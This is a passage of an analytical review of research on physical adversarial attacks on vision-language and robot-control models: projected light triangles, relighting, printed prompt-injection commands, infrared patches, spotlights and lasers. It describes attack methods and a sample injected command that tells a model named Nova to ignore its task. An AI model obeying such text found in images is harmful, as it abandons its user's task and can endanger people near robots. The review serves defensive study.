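| InstructBLIP (4.1B) | 17 | 22% | 53 | 78% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L (3.4B) | 21 | 28% | 57 | 90% |
| OpenFlamingo (3B) | 28 | 41% | 42 | 93% |

The caption scores don't support the claim. LLaVA-1.5 has twice as many parameters as the smaller BLIP-2 but lost slightly more. Size also can't explain why the losses of InstructBLIP and the larger BLIP-2 differ by 8 points, because those two models have the same number of parameters. They also have the same type of encoder and the same language model, and they received pictures made against the same version of CLIP. The difference may come from InstructBLIP's training on instructions, or from its Q-Former, which takes the user's prompt into account.

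The evidence for an effect of model size is stronger for answers than for captions, although Zhao and colleagues saw no such effect on answers. The losses show no pattern in percentage points, but OpenFlamingo started with only 45 per cent correct, so it could not have lost 57 points. As a share of the original score, the losses track model size almost perfectly, rising from about 60 per cent for the 7B models to over 90 per cent for the smallest.

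Six models are too few to show whether size explains the pattern, especially since size and design vary together here. Both 7B models are versions of LLaVA, which passes hundreds of visual tokens to its language model. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former to compress the image into 32 vectors, and OpenFlamingo also compresses it. A small triangle leaves most of LLaVA's patches uncovered, but it could affect all 32 Q-Former vectors because each can draw on the whole image. This is only a guess, but it would produce the same pattern even if size had no effect.

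LLaVA-1.5 also comes in a 13B version with the same image encoder. Mei and colleagues attacked both sizes with their noise. Testing both with MSLA's triangles would isolate the effect of language model size much better than comparing LLaVA with BLIP-2.

### How much harm does random relighting do?

Liu and colleagues also tested these models on their randomly relit photographs. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on questions fell from 64 per cent to 50 per cent with random lighting and to 43 per cent with optimised lighting. Random lighting alone accounted for 14 of the 21 points lost. The other 7 are within the margin of error of about 8 points for comparing two separate samples of 300 questions, although comparing the answers question by question could give a clearer result.

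LLaVA-1.6 is an extreme case. Random lighting accounted for 3 of the 21 points that the larger BLIP-2 lost on questions, and 5 of the 26 that OpenFlamingo lost. Across all six models, random lighting accounts for 42 per cent of ITA's damage to answers and 45 per cent of its damage to captions.

LLaVA-1.6 was also easy to disrupt on questions but hard to disrupt on captions. Random lighting lowered its caption score by only 3 points, compared with 10.5 for optimised lighting, while LLaVA-1.5 lost almost 10 points to random lighting and 15 to optimised lighting. There is no obvious reason for LLaVA-1.6 to differ so much between tasks, or for two such similar models to differ on captions. Because the differences are so erratic, the average over the six models is a safer guide than the result for any one of them.

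MSLA has no such control, but random triangles could plausibly account for an even larger share of the damage to LLaVA than to CLIP, because the search targeted CLIP's labels, not captions or answers.

### Can GPT-4 be trusted to grade the text?

Neither group checked GPT-4's grades against human ones, so the evidence on LLM judges has to come from other tests.

Model judges are fairly good at grading right-or-wrong answers. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026) tested a judge on 100 open-ended questions about hazards in logistics. Its grades agreed across three runs more than 93 per cent of the time and matched those of human experts more than 87 per cent of the time. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four GPT and Gemini models regraded 250 answers from vision-language models and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867 (1 is perfect agreement). Ratings by four people also correlated well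 with one judge's grades (0.82). Most disagreements arose because the judge matched keywords superficially or was too lenient.

Agreement between judges doesn't by itself make their scores reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small open models that agreed with each other more than either agreed with people. Their correlations with human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34, and both gave higher marks than people did, one of them by 23 points on average. GPT-4 is much stronger, but stronger models can also be too generous. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether particular verbs described 100 images. Both accepted too many verbs, and they often disagreed with each other.

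Grades on a scale are less exact than verdicts of right or wrong. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), LLM judges gave the same grade as people on 35 to 70 per cent of items, depending on what they were grading, and were within one point on 85 to 100 per cent. The comparison used only 20 items.

Errors of that size hardly affect an average. If each caption grade were off by about 1.5 points out of ten in a random direction, the average over 300 captions would typically be off by less than 0.1 points, or one percentage point. By comparison, LLaVA-1.5's captions lost 22 percentage points.

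A consistent bias is more serious, and leniency is the one that researchers report most often. If a judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers and rejects a share g of the right ones, the measured fall is

(1 − f − g) × the true fall

If grading marked 10 per cent of correct answers wrong and 10 per cent of wrong answers correct, a true fall of 55 points in accuracy would look like 44. Ordinary grading errors would therefore make the attack look weaker than it is.

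The MSLA scores, however, are too low for GPT-4 to have been more than slightly lenient. If it had accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers, OpenFlamingo would have scored at least about 10 per cent under attack, but it scored 3 per cent. GPT-4 must have rejected nearly every wrong answer, and it may have rejected some right ones too. For example, if it compared the captions with descriptions of the original photographs, it could have marked a model down for correctly mentioning a pink triangle.

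Scores of 3 and 6 per cent also seem strangely low compared with guessing. If a quarter of the questions had yes-or-no answers, a model that guessed those at random and got everything else wrong would score 12.5 per cent. Many other questions, such as the colour of a banana, are easy to answer without looking at the picture. Yet with a half-transparent triangle on at most 5 per cent of the picture, OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 apparently scored lower than guessing might have. The questions may have included very few that a model could guess, the triangle may have pushed answers systematically the wrong way, or GPT-4 may have graded more strictly than it did for Liu and colleagues.

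Zhao and colleagues could check the last of these with little effort by running the original photographs through their own prompts, questions and judge. If BLIP-2 still scored about 63 per cent, its fall to 6 per cent would be much easier to believe.

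## What happened when the light was projected onto real objects?

Light from a torch also made these models misdescribe real objects. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, versions of CLIP gave wrong labels, and models that write text, including LLaVA, a BLIP model and OpenFlamingo, gave false captions and answers. The attack can work outside a computer, but the physical test was too small and too loosely controlled to show how often it does.

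### One pattern for each scene

Zhao and colleagues filmed everyday objects from the 80 COCO categories under normal light, using a phone on a tripod. They then ran the search on frames from each video to find a triangle that made the model choose a wrong label. To reproduce the triangle, they shone a torch through a paper cutout and a plastic sheet of matching colour, and filmed the object again. Each video lasted about five to seven seconds.

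This gives the attack a large advantage, because each pattern only has to work on one object in one position, from one viewpoint. An attacker outside the laboratory would have to photograph the scene from near the target's camera, run the search, make the cutout and return before anyone moved the object. Doing this is realistic for a road sign but much less so for a computer mouse.

The tripod also removes most of the variation that a camera would encounter in real use. Successive frames differ only in sensor noise, small changes in focus or exposure, and any movement of the torch. Zhong and colleagues tested their shadow attack under harder conditions by moving the camera towards the road sign while the shadow stayed in place.

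### What a frame-level success rate measures

For classification, Zhao and colleagues report a frame-level attack success rate, the share of evaluated frames in one video that the model misclassifies. They show this rate beside example frames on which the attack succeeded.

A high rate means that the error lasts for most of those few seconds. It doesn't give the chance that the attack will work on another object. At 30 frames per second, a six-second video contains 180 frames, which sounds like a large sample, but they are nearly the same picture. A standard correction for n related measurements is

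effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results for any two frames. If ρ is 0.5, the 180 frames are worth about two independent ones. If it is 0.9, they are worth barely more than one. To estimate how often the attack works on new objects, it makes more sense to count videos than frames.

The harm done by a given error rate depends on how a system uses the video. Suppose 40 per cent of the frames get the same wrong label and the rest get the right one. A system that takes the most common label over the whole video would still be right, but one that picks a single frame at random would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Timing also matters, because if all the errors came in one block, perhaps while the phone was adjusting its exposure, a system that takes the most common label in each second would be wrong throughout that block.

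### From a bowl to a sink

The physical evidence for captioning and question answering consists of examples, with no success rates. In normal light, one model correctly described "a bowl on a shelf", but under the projected triangle of light, its caption became "a coffee table with a built-in sink". In the question-answering examples, models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control.

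None of these wrong objects is triangular, so the models were probably not just naming the triangle, as they may have been with the digital "umbrella" and "kite". Some of the mistakes look more like confusion between similar objects. A bowl and a sink are both rounded and hollow, and a mouse and a remote control are both small plastic objects held in one hand. The light may have hidden the details that tell them apart, although this doesn't explain as easily why a backpack was mistaken for a vase.

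Zhao and colleagues chose their caption examples from frames that had been captioned wrongly. Almost any model makes occasional mistakes. One that misdescribed 1 per cent of frames at random would have an 84 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 180 frames. The true chance would be lower because the frames are so similar, but not negligible. Captioning every frame of both videos, with and without the triangle, would show how much the light changed the captions.

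If the patterns came from a search on CLIP, as they did in the digital test, each of these errors required the attack to work both under real light and on a model that the search never used. That makes the examples more striking, but it also makes a success rate more important, because the attack could often fail at either step and a set of selected examples would not show it.

### Why did OpenAI's CLIP hold up better against real light?

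In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest of the four CLIP models to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. This pattern reversed in the physical test, where Zhao and colleagues cite EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP as examples of models with higher frame-level attack success rates, and OpenAI's CLIP as an example of one with a lower rate.

This could easily be chance. A rate from one short video depends heavily on the object, so if the models were tested on different objects, the comparison partly reflects which object was harder.

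Selection may also have affected the results. Zhao and colleagues could project a triangle only if the search had found one that worked on the video frames. On EVA-CLIP, the digital search failed for over a third of the COCO photographs. If it failed about as often on the filmed objects, the remaining objects would tend to be ones that are difficult for EVA-CLIP. For OpenAI's CLIP, the search would succeed on nearly every object, including some on which the attack barely works.

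OpenAI's CLIP might also be especially sensitive to something that a painted triangle does and a lamp doesn't, such as darkening part of the picture. The digital shadow attack gives this idea little support. It harmed OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP about equally, yet OpenCLIP did badly against real light.

Zhao and colleagues also compared heatmaps from matching frames with and without the light. For EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP, the highlighted area moved far from the object, while for OpenAI's CLIP it hardly moved. This difference doesn't explain the reversal, because a model that still gives the right label would normally still rely on the object.

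A better experiment would make one triangle against each of the four models, film the same objects under every triangle, and run every model on every video. That would give 16 success rates per object, enough to tell whether a result reflects a difficult object, a strong pattern or a weak model. For now, the reversal is a good reason not to use the digital ranking to decide which model is safest in front of a real camera.

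### A painted triangle and a projected one

The triangle used in the search differs from the one a torch projects. If MSLA uses the standard mixing formula, its half-opaque blue triangle changes a grey wall from (200, 200, 200) to about (100, 100, 228), halving the red and green, but a blue lamp can't remove any red or green. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much this matters, so the figures that follow are calculated.

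A camera can lower the red and green values by reducing its exposure, but this also darkens the rest of the picture. It is therefore more useful to compare the red light recorded inside the triangle with the red light recorded on the bare wall beside it. Pixel values are not proportional to light, so they have to be converted first. After conversion, the painted triangle has 22 per cent as much red light as the wall around it. With a projected triangle, the figure can't fall below 100 per cent at any exposure, because exposure changes both areas by the same factor. Some phones brighten and darken different parts of a picture separately, which could shift the figure somewhat.

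A dark blue triangle on a pale wall is therefore close to impossible to project, although it is easy to paint. Matching just the colour inside the triangle would take about five times as much blue light as the room already provides, and the exposure would have to be cut to 22 per cent of its original level. That cut would darken the rest of the wall from (200, 200, 200) to about (100, 100, 100), so the model would receive a very different picture from the one tested in the search.

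The gap is much smaller on dark objects. A bright enough lamp can imitate the painted triangle wherever each of the triangle's three colour values is at least as high as the surface's. A randomly chosen colour has about a 60 per cent chance of meeting this condition on a dark grey surface of (40, 40, 40), and about a 1 per cent chance on a pale one of (200, 200, 200). The search should therefore predict the effect of real light much better for a black backpack than for a white bowl.

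Zhao and colleagues narrow this gap by starting the search from the plastic sheet's colour as the target camera records it. This doesn't correct for how much of that colour the object reflects, and the formula still darkens pale surfaces.

A closer simulation would need one more photograph. The attacker could photograph the object with the coloured light spread evenly over it, and again with the light off. After converting both pictures to actual light levels and correcting for any change in exposure, the program could subtract one from the other to find how much light the torch adds at each point. It could then add triangular pieces of this difference to the original picture instead of painting over it. This would account for the object's colour and shape as well as the equipment.

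The mismatch also makes the successful examples harder to interpret. On pale objects, the light in the video must have looked quite different from the triangle that the search chose, yet the models still made mistakes. Huang and Ling similarly found that untargeted projector attacks often worked even when the intended pattern was poorly reproduced. Perhaps MSLA's patterns still work when reproduced with large errors, or many other triangles would have worked just as well.

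### What the physical test leaves out

Zhao and colleagues report no control with an unoptimised light, which they would have needed to tell these two possibilities apart. They could have moved the same triangle to another part of the object, or used a cutout made for a different object. If those lights caused nearly as many errors, the search would be contributing little, and anyone with a torch and a coloured filter could cause similar errors without access to a model. A plain white triangle would also have shown whether the colour matters.

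Zhao and colleagues don't report an overall physical success rate, how many scenes they filmed or how many attempts failed. A few successful examples would be much less impressive if there had been 50 other attempts than if they were the only ones.

Even if the attack had succeeded in every scene, testing only a few scenes would leave its true success rate uncertain. With n independent scenes and no failures, the lower limit of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 55 per cent for five scenes, 74 per cent for ten and 90 per cent for thirty.

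The paper also doesn't test the effects of distance, viewing angle or surrounding light. Torch distance and camera distance would need separate tests, because moving the torch away weakens the light, while moving the camera away leaves the triangle covering the same share of the object. Without measurements of the torch and the room light, other researchers can't tell how strong the projected triangle was or repeat the test under the same conditions.

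### Printed commands on a camera vehicle

Tests of this kind do exist for another physical attack on VLMs. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed commands on ordinary objects and placed the objects in front of a small vehicle with a camera. A VLM on a server received the pictures and chose the vehicle's next move. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in material that a model is only supposed to process. For example, a message on a paper bag might tell a navigation model called Nova to ignore its task and answer "No".

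In a small preliminary experiment, Ling and colleagues told four chat models that their name was Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture. When the picture contained a general command to answer "No", ChatGPT and Claude tended to obey, while Gemini and Doubao kept counting. All four obeyed a command addressed to Nova but ignored one addressed to Bob.

The attacker prepares the message without ever querying the target:

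1. A language model writes a large set of possible commands that include the target's name.
2. The attacker pastes each command into pictures of a scene at random positions, sizes and angles.
3. An open VLM, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, reads the text back. The attacker keeps the command that it reads most reliably.
4. CLIP's attention maps, averaged over a series of frames, suggest where to put the object.

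Unlike MSLA, this attack needs no label list or output probabilities, and the attacker doesn't have to know what the user will ask. It is also targeted, because Ling and colleagues count a success only if the answer contains the word specified in the command.

They tested six models from 2024 or earlier on navigation tasks. The success rate was 80 per cent for Llama 3.2 90B and between 92 and 98 per cent for the other five, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then varied the conditions:

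| Condition | Range of success rates across the six models |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 61–100% |
| Night | 55–97% |
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Text facing the camera | 67–99% |
| Text at 45 degrees | 53–82% |
| Text at 60 degrees | 3–31% |
| Clear picture | 67–99% |
| Very blurred picture | 25–55% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is fair up to 20 degrees, where success hardly changes, but not at 60. Their claim of strong robustness to distance also fits the results at one or two metres much better than those at five. The headline success rate of over 80 per cent was measured in favourable conditions, and the extra tests show that it falls quickly outside them.

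They also ran a small version of the control that MSLA lacks. They put three commands of different quality on the same object in the same place. The command that Llama read most reliably had the highest success rate, and the one it read least reliably never worked. In another test, they moved the same object between three places, and the success rate ranged from 70 to 87 per cent. In these two small comparisons, the choice of command therefore mattered far more than the object's location.

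These results can't fill the gaps in the MSLA test, because printed text and coloured light fail for different reasons. Text stops working when the model can no longer read it. Volunteers rated the text's readability at 5 out of 5 from one metre and 2 from five metres. A projected triangle has no fine detail to lose, so it might still work at a greater camera distance than a printed command. Daylight makes a sign easier to read but can wash out a torch beam. An attack with light could well show the opposite pattern to text, losing little effectiveness over a few metres but a lot between night and day.

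### A cold patch for infrared cameras

Infrared cameras record heat instead of visible colour. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a cold patch to attack VLMs they had adapted to infrared images. The patch is a five-by-five grid of squares. A search decides which squares to outline and how much to curve each edge, so the pattern stays simple enough to make from real materials.

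MSLA makes a new triangle for each scene, whereas this search produces one pattern to use on every picture of a person. It works on the image encoder's vectors. The researchers first collect the vectors for many ordinary pictures of people, calculate their average μ, and find the main directions U in which they vary, for example because of pose or body size. For a picture with the patch, whose vector is z′, the search tries to increase

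r = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ)‖²

The expression subtracts the average vector for pictures of people from the new vector, removes the part that looks like normal variation, and measures the size of what is left. A large r means the picture no longer resembles the usual pictures of people. Two smaller terms disturb the pattern of distances between the vectors and limit the patch's size and contrast. An attacker needs no label list or gradients, but does need access to the encoder's vectors, which most commercial services don't reveal.

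While searching, the program bends, rotates and resizes each candidate patch and varies the picture's brightness and noise. MSLA's published objective does not include these variations. They matter more for a patch on clothing, which folds as the person moves, but a projected triangle would also have to work at different angles and exposures.

In the digital test on 300 pictures of people, the patch made OpenAI's CLIP mislabel 94 per cent of them. The rate was 62 per cent for OpenCLIP, 48 per cent for EVA-CLIP and 34 per cent for Meta-CLIP. Three older infrared patterns had rates between 18 and 34 per cent. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model in this test, as it was under MSLA, although the versions tested here had been retrained on infrared pictures that a program generated from COCO photographs.

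For the physical test, a person wore cold patches at 24°C, hidden from bystanders between two layers of clothing. The camera filmed from 6.2 to 11.0 metres indoors and from 7.8 to 12.6 metres outdoors, at various angles, for about 80 to 90 seconds in each place. Hu and colleagues used the pattern from the digital search unchanged and report that it remained effective in real scenes.

The infrared test used three frames per second to avoid counting near-duplicates. At that rate, each scene gives up to about 270 frames from a range of distances and angles, while an MSLA video would give 15 to 21 from a single position. The test covers only one indoor and one outdoor sequence, so its frames are good evidence about distance and angle but weaker evidence about new places and people.

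| | Projected triangle (MSLA) | Printed command | Infrared patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern made for | One scene | Many scenes | Any picture of a person |
| Camera distance | Fixed | 1 to 5 m | 6.2 to 12.6 m |
| Viewing angle | Fixed | 0 to 60 degrees | Varied |
| Surroundings | No comparison reported | Day, dusk and night | Indoors and outdoors |

Tests with cold patches don't show whether an attack with coloured light would succeed under the same conditions. But Chengyin Hu and Yiwei Wei co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same month, and most of the infrared procedure would work equally well with a torch and an ordinary camera.

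### Was MSLA the first physical attack on VLMs?

MSLA was not the first physically deployable adversarial attack framework against VLMs, contrary to the wording of Zhao and colleagues' claim. Cao and colleagues published SceneTAP in December 2024, 16 months before the MSLA paper. SceneTAP uses misleading text planned to suit the style and layout of a scene, and according to Ling and colleagues, the text still misled VLMs after it was printed and rephotographed. Ling and colleagues' own attack appeared in January 2026, three months before MSLA.

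The claim covers physical attacks in general, so it includes attacks that use printed text, even though these exploit a model's ability to read while light interferes with how the model recognises objects. Some earlier attacks also did not use text. In the infrared paper, Hu and colleagues list physical patch attacks on large VLMs among previous work.

Before MSLA, Ling and colleagues had tested six models while varying the lighting, distance, angle, blur and carrier object. Their physical study was more systematic than MSLA's, so it is hard to accept Zhao and colleagues' further claim that nobody had systematically studied physical attacks on VLMs.

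Ling and colleagues also claim the first physical prompt injection attack, even though their own comparison marks SceneTAP as physically feasible. They distinguish their attack from SceneTAP on the grounds that SceneTAP requires the attacker to know the user's question. Hu and colleagues make the much narrower claim that theirs is the first universal physical patch designed for infrared VLMs.

MSLA may well be the first attack to search for a pattern of coloured light and then project it onto real objects to fool models such as CLIP and LLaVA. ITA and LightD relight image files, and the earlier projector, shadow and reflected-light attacks were physical but targeted ordinary classifiers. A broader claim, that MSLA is the first to use real light against any VLM, depends partly on whether robot controllers built from VLMs count, since other researchers have tested those with real spotlights.

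## Do real and simulated lights also mislead robots?

Real light can make robot arms fail at simple tasks. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports that a coloured spotlight cut one robot model's success at putting a ball in a bin from 27 out of 40 attempts to none. Robots that navigate homes have also failed under changed lighting, but only in simulation.

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used lasers and a projector against robot arms that run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A version of the paper was public in November 2025, five months before MSLA's, so if VLA models count as VLMs, MSLA was not the first attack to use real light on one.

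### From captions to movements

OpenVLA, a widely used open VLA model, is similar to LLaVA in many ways. Its developers started from a VLM and divided the possible movements into discrete steps, so the model outputs a movement as a series of tokens, as LLaVA outputs words. Each action consists of seven numbers, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Other VLA models, such as SmolVLA and π0.5, add a separate network, the action expert, to output continuous movements.

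Unlike a wrong caption, a wrong movement changes the next image the model receives. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a disturbed image alters a robot's movement, which changes the robot's position and its camera's viewpoint, and the next movement then depends on the new image. Errors can grow through this loop, but the loop can also correct them. For example, an arm that has reached too far left for a ball gets a new image in which the ball is to its right.

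How often the robot can correct itself depends on how many movements it plans at once. SmolVLA and π0.5 plan 50 at a time. In Watanabe and colleagues' physical tests, the arm made 30 movements per second and each attempt lasted up to 15 seconds. If the model made a new plan only after the arm finished the last one, it would plan about nine times in a 15-second attempt.

Suppose a light spoils each of nine plans with a probability of 10 per cent. If every spoiled plan ruins the task, the robot succeeds in 39 per cent of attempts (0.9⁹). If it recovers from half of the spoiled plans, it succeeds in 63 per cent. Recovery is harder under a lamp that stays on, because the light that caused the first error also affects the next image. A robot's failure rate therefore can't be compared directly with the share of photographs that LLaVA describes wrongly.

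### A real spotlight over a robot arm

Watanabe and colleagues call their attack FLARE. The attacker sets up a lamp over the robot's workspace, points it at the centre and leaves it unchanged. Six numbers describe the light: the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour, its intensity, the lamp's height and the beam angle. As in MSLA, the light falls on the scene, but it has no special shape and covers a much larger area.

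The search for a harmful setting takes place in a simulator. For each setting, the program runs the robot through several tasks and calculates

score = average distance from the normal path + 2 × distance from it at the end + 5 if the task fails

where both distances are between the gripper's positions with and without the attack. The search tries 300 settings. The first 50 are random, and a statistical model then uses the earlier scores to suggest settings that are likely to do more harm. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, but does need to run the model. With five tasks per setting, the search takes at least 1,500 simulated attempts.

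LIBERO is a standard collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. The table gives success rates in per cent on three LIBERO task sets, with 500 attempts per set for SmolVLA.

| Model and task set | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, arrangements of objects | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, different objects | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, longer tasks | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0 |
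| OpenVLA, arrangements of objects | 84.0 | not reported | 1.6 |
| OpenVLA, different objects | 64.8 | not reported | 11.2 |
| OpenVLA, longer tasks | 54.8 | not reported | 10.4 |

Random spotlights account for 62 to 91 per cent of SmolVLA's losses. The model was already failing under most unfamiliar spotlights, so the search mainly removed the few remaining successes. One reason may be that SmolVLA learned the tasks in a simulator without shadows or reflections, while the tests included both. Watanabe and colleagues similarly conclude that the models generalise poorly and that an attacker needs little skill to exploit this.

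The optimised light also made the errors larger. On the longer tasks, the gripper strayed up to 115.5 cm from its normal path, compared with 61.6 cm under random spotlights. Errors this large are more serious than a dropped ball because the arm could hit someone.

For the physical test, the researchers used a small six-jointed arm with one camera in front of it and another on its wrist. Both cameras adjusted their exposure and white balance automatically. They took several light settings from the simulator, using only red, green and blue light, and kept the one that worked best on the real arm. In the first task, the arm had to put a red ball in a black bin. In the second, it had to pick the red or the blue ball, depending on the instruction.

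| Model and task | Attempts per condition | Success in normal light | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, one ball | 40 | 67.5% | 0% |
| π0.5, one ball | 40 | 77.5% | 25.0% |
| SmolVLA, two balls | 80 | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| π0.5, two balls | 80 | 47.5% | 18.8% |

There were no successes in 40 attempts, so the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from 0 to 8.8 per cent. This result applies only to this arm, this lamp and a ball in one of four starting positions. It is still much stronger evidence than Zhao and colleagues offer for MSLA under real light, where they show selected examples of wrong captions and answers without giving rates.

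The physical test has no random spotlight for comparison. Judging by the simulation, any bright coloured lamp might have done nearly as much damage.

It's unclear how much of this applies to LLaVA. SmolVLA's image encoder was pretrained, and the researchers kept its weights frozen. For the real arm, they fine-tuned a published version of SmolVLA on only 50 demonstrations of the one-ball task. The encoder may have handled the coloured light well enough while the action expert, which had learned this task from so few examples, did not. Someone could test this by showing the same images to the VLM inside SmolVLA and asking what is on the table. If it still answered "a red ball", the weakness would be in the action expert, which LLaVA doesn't have.

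### Training against light can make a robot ignore colour

Watanabe and colleagues first tried to remedy this with standard data augmentation, varying the colours and brightness of the training images. They shifted hues by up to 180 degrees in either direction, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and made smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. In simulation, this seemed to solve the problem. SmolVLA's success rates under the optimised spotlight were 78.8, 93.2 and 47.2 per cent on the three task sets, close to its results in normal light.

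The researchers then removed all colour from the images. The original SmolVLA had success rates of 0, 10 and 0 per cent. The retrained version scored 80.1, 90.5 and 47.8 per cent, about the same as with colour. It had learned to rely on shape and position, which is enough for most LIBERO tasks because they rarely include two objects that differ only in colour.

When the real arm had to choose between two balls in normal light, the retrained SmolVLA succeeded in 48.8 per cent of attempts, 30 percentage points below the original. The published percentages imply that it completed the task with the right ball 39 times and failed by taking the wrong one 37 times, so its choice of ball was no better than chance. This makes sense given the training, because if the instruction asks for the red ball while the image shows that ball in green, purple or yellow, the word "red" no longer helps to predict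 which ball to pick up.

ChromaGuard, the researchers' alternative, makes the same changes but leaves the hue alone. With it, SmolVLA chose between the two balls successfully in 95.0 per cent of attempts in normal light and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight. On the one-ball task, the rates were 85.0 and 67.5 per cent. On a harder test with red and pink objects, they were 82.5 and 72.5 per cent, over 40 attempts each. When the researchers used much narrower ranges for saturation and brightness, success with two balls under the spotlight fell to 45 per cent.

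The results for π0.5 are less impressive. With ChromaGuard, it succeeded with two balls in 51.3 per cent of attempts in normal light, and every failure came from taking the wrong ball. This is again about what choosing at random would achieve, though the original π0.5 was hardly better, with 38 successes and 35 wrong balls. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its earlier training is the cause. The evidence that ChromaGuard preserves the use of colour comes from SmolVLA alone.

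SmolVLA's image encoder was frozen, so its image features must contain the same colour information after ordinary augmentation as before, and the layers trained afterwards must have stopped using it. Watanabe and colleagues' claim that this augmentation turns the image encoder into something close to a greyscale processor therefore can't be right for SmolVLA.

The same thing could happen to LLaVA, because its training also leaves the image encoder unchanged. If developers paired images in shifted colours with captions written for the originals, the language model could learn to ignore colour while still naming objects correctly. Nobody has tested this with FLARE's method, but developers could easily check by including questions about colour whenever they test a retrained model.

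Training against visual disturbances may also leave other weaknesses in place. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested VLA models under 17 disturbances to their images, instructions, actions and surroundings. Models designed to resist visual disturbances did not become more robust to the other kinds.

### Lasers and projectors aimed at the camera

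A laser aimed into the camera lens doesn't reflect off the scene first, so the colour of the objects doesn't affect it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats signals sent directly into the sensor separately from changes to the robot's surroundings.

Lu and colleagues tested six attacks on cameras, of which three use light:

- Laser blinding overloads the sensor until it can no longer record the scene properly.
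- Laser colour strips exploit the fact that many sensors record an image row by row. A laser that flickers quickly enough colours some rows and leaves others alone.
- Light projection adds a false picture, either by casting it on the scene or by sending it straight into the lens.

The other three use electromagnetic interference or ultrasound. Unlike MSLA, none of the six involves a search for a pattern designed to mislead a particular model. Lu and colleagues varied settings such as the strength of the light.

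They call their method "Real-Sim-Real". It works in four steps:

1. Aim the laser or projector in the laboratory and record the pattern it produces. For the colour strips, they used a simulation that other researchers had already published.
2. Add the pattern to the images from a simulated robot's camera, at weak, medium and strong settings.
3. Run four VLA models on LIBERO tasks with these images to find harmful settings.
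4. Use those settings against a real arm that picks up and places blocks.

The first four rows of the table give average success rates over four sets of simulated tasks, with each attack at its strong setting. The last four rows give successes out of ten with the real arm.

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no attack | 77% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| Simulated, laser blinding | 0% | 48% | 53% | 61% |
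| Simulated, laser colour strips | 6% | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| Simulated, light projection | 39% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Real, no attack | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Real, laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real, laser colour strips | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Real, light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simulated and physical results for light projection hardly agree, although Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between the two. In simulation, the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast fell by at most four points. With the real projector, the three models succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 of 30 without it. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

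The appendix to Lu and colleagues' extended version suggests why the simulation understated the effect of real light. The program lays a partly transparent picture over the camera image at a set distance from its centre, without calculating how the light would fall on the table, the blocks or the arm. A real projector can also change the camera's exposure and light up the view from the wrist. The real arm had also learned its task from only one hour of demonstrations, so it may have been less robust than the simulated ones. MSLA's painted triangle, by contrast, may overstate what real light does.

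Laser blinding provides little evidence about LLaVA in particular, because an overloaded sensor produces an image that lacks the information any model would need. A person looking at the image would fail too. The projector is closer to MSLA, but Lu and colleagues don't specify whether it lit the scene or the lens in the robot test. Their results also come from robot tasks and don't show what a captioning model would write.

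Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the training data includes attacked images. They applied attacks to 30 per cent of the data, choosing the strength and which of the six camera attacks to use at random. For OpenVLA, average success rose from 24 to 68 per cent under medium-strength colour strips and from 53 to 70 per cent under medium laser blinding. It rose only from 42 to 45 per cent under medium light projection. Success without an attack fell by about three percentage points.

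The researchers tested the retrained models only in simulation and on the same six attacks used in training, yet they describe the result as robustness to disturbances outside the model's training data. For projection, where the simulation was least accurate, these results can't show whether the training would help a real robot.

### A soft spot of light in simulation

Early tests of lighting on robot models were simpler. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) multiplied every pixel in the camera image by a brightness factor between 0 and 2. This darkens or brightens the whole image but does not create a patch of light.

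*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for a harmful patch of light instead. Liu and Ruan had also led the work on ITA, and *Eva-VLA* models light with the same bell-shaped formula, but with one spot instead of three. It also uses ITA's evolutionary search, CMA-ES, which tries ten settings in each of 50 rounds.

The score increases as the robot's movements point further away from its normal ones. But a robot can often complete a task by a different route, so an unusual movement isn't necessarily an error. Liu and colleagues therefore add a large bonus to the score when the task fails.

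The table gives the share of simulated LIBERO tasks that failed, averaged over four task sets.

| Model | Normal light | Random light | Optimised light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
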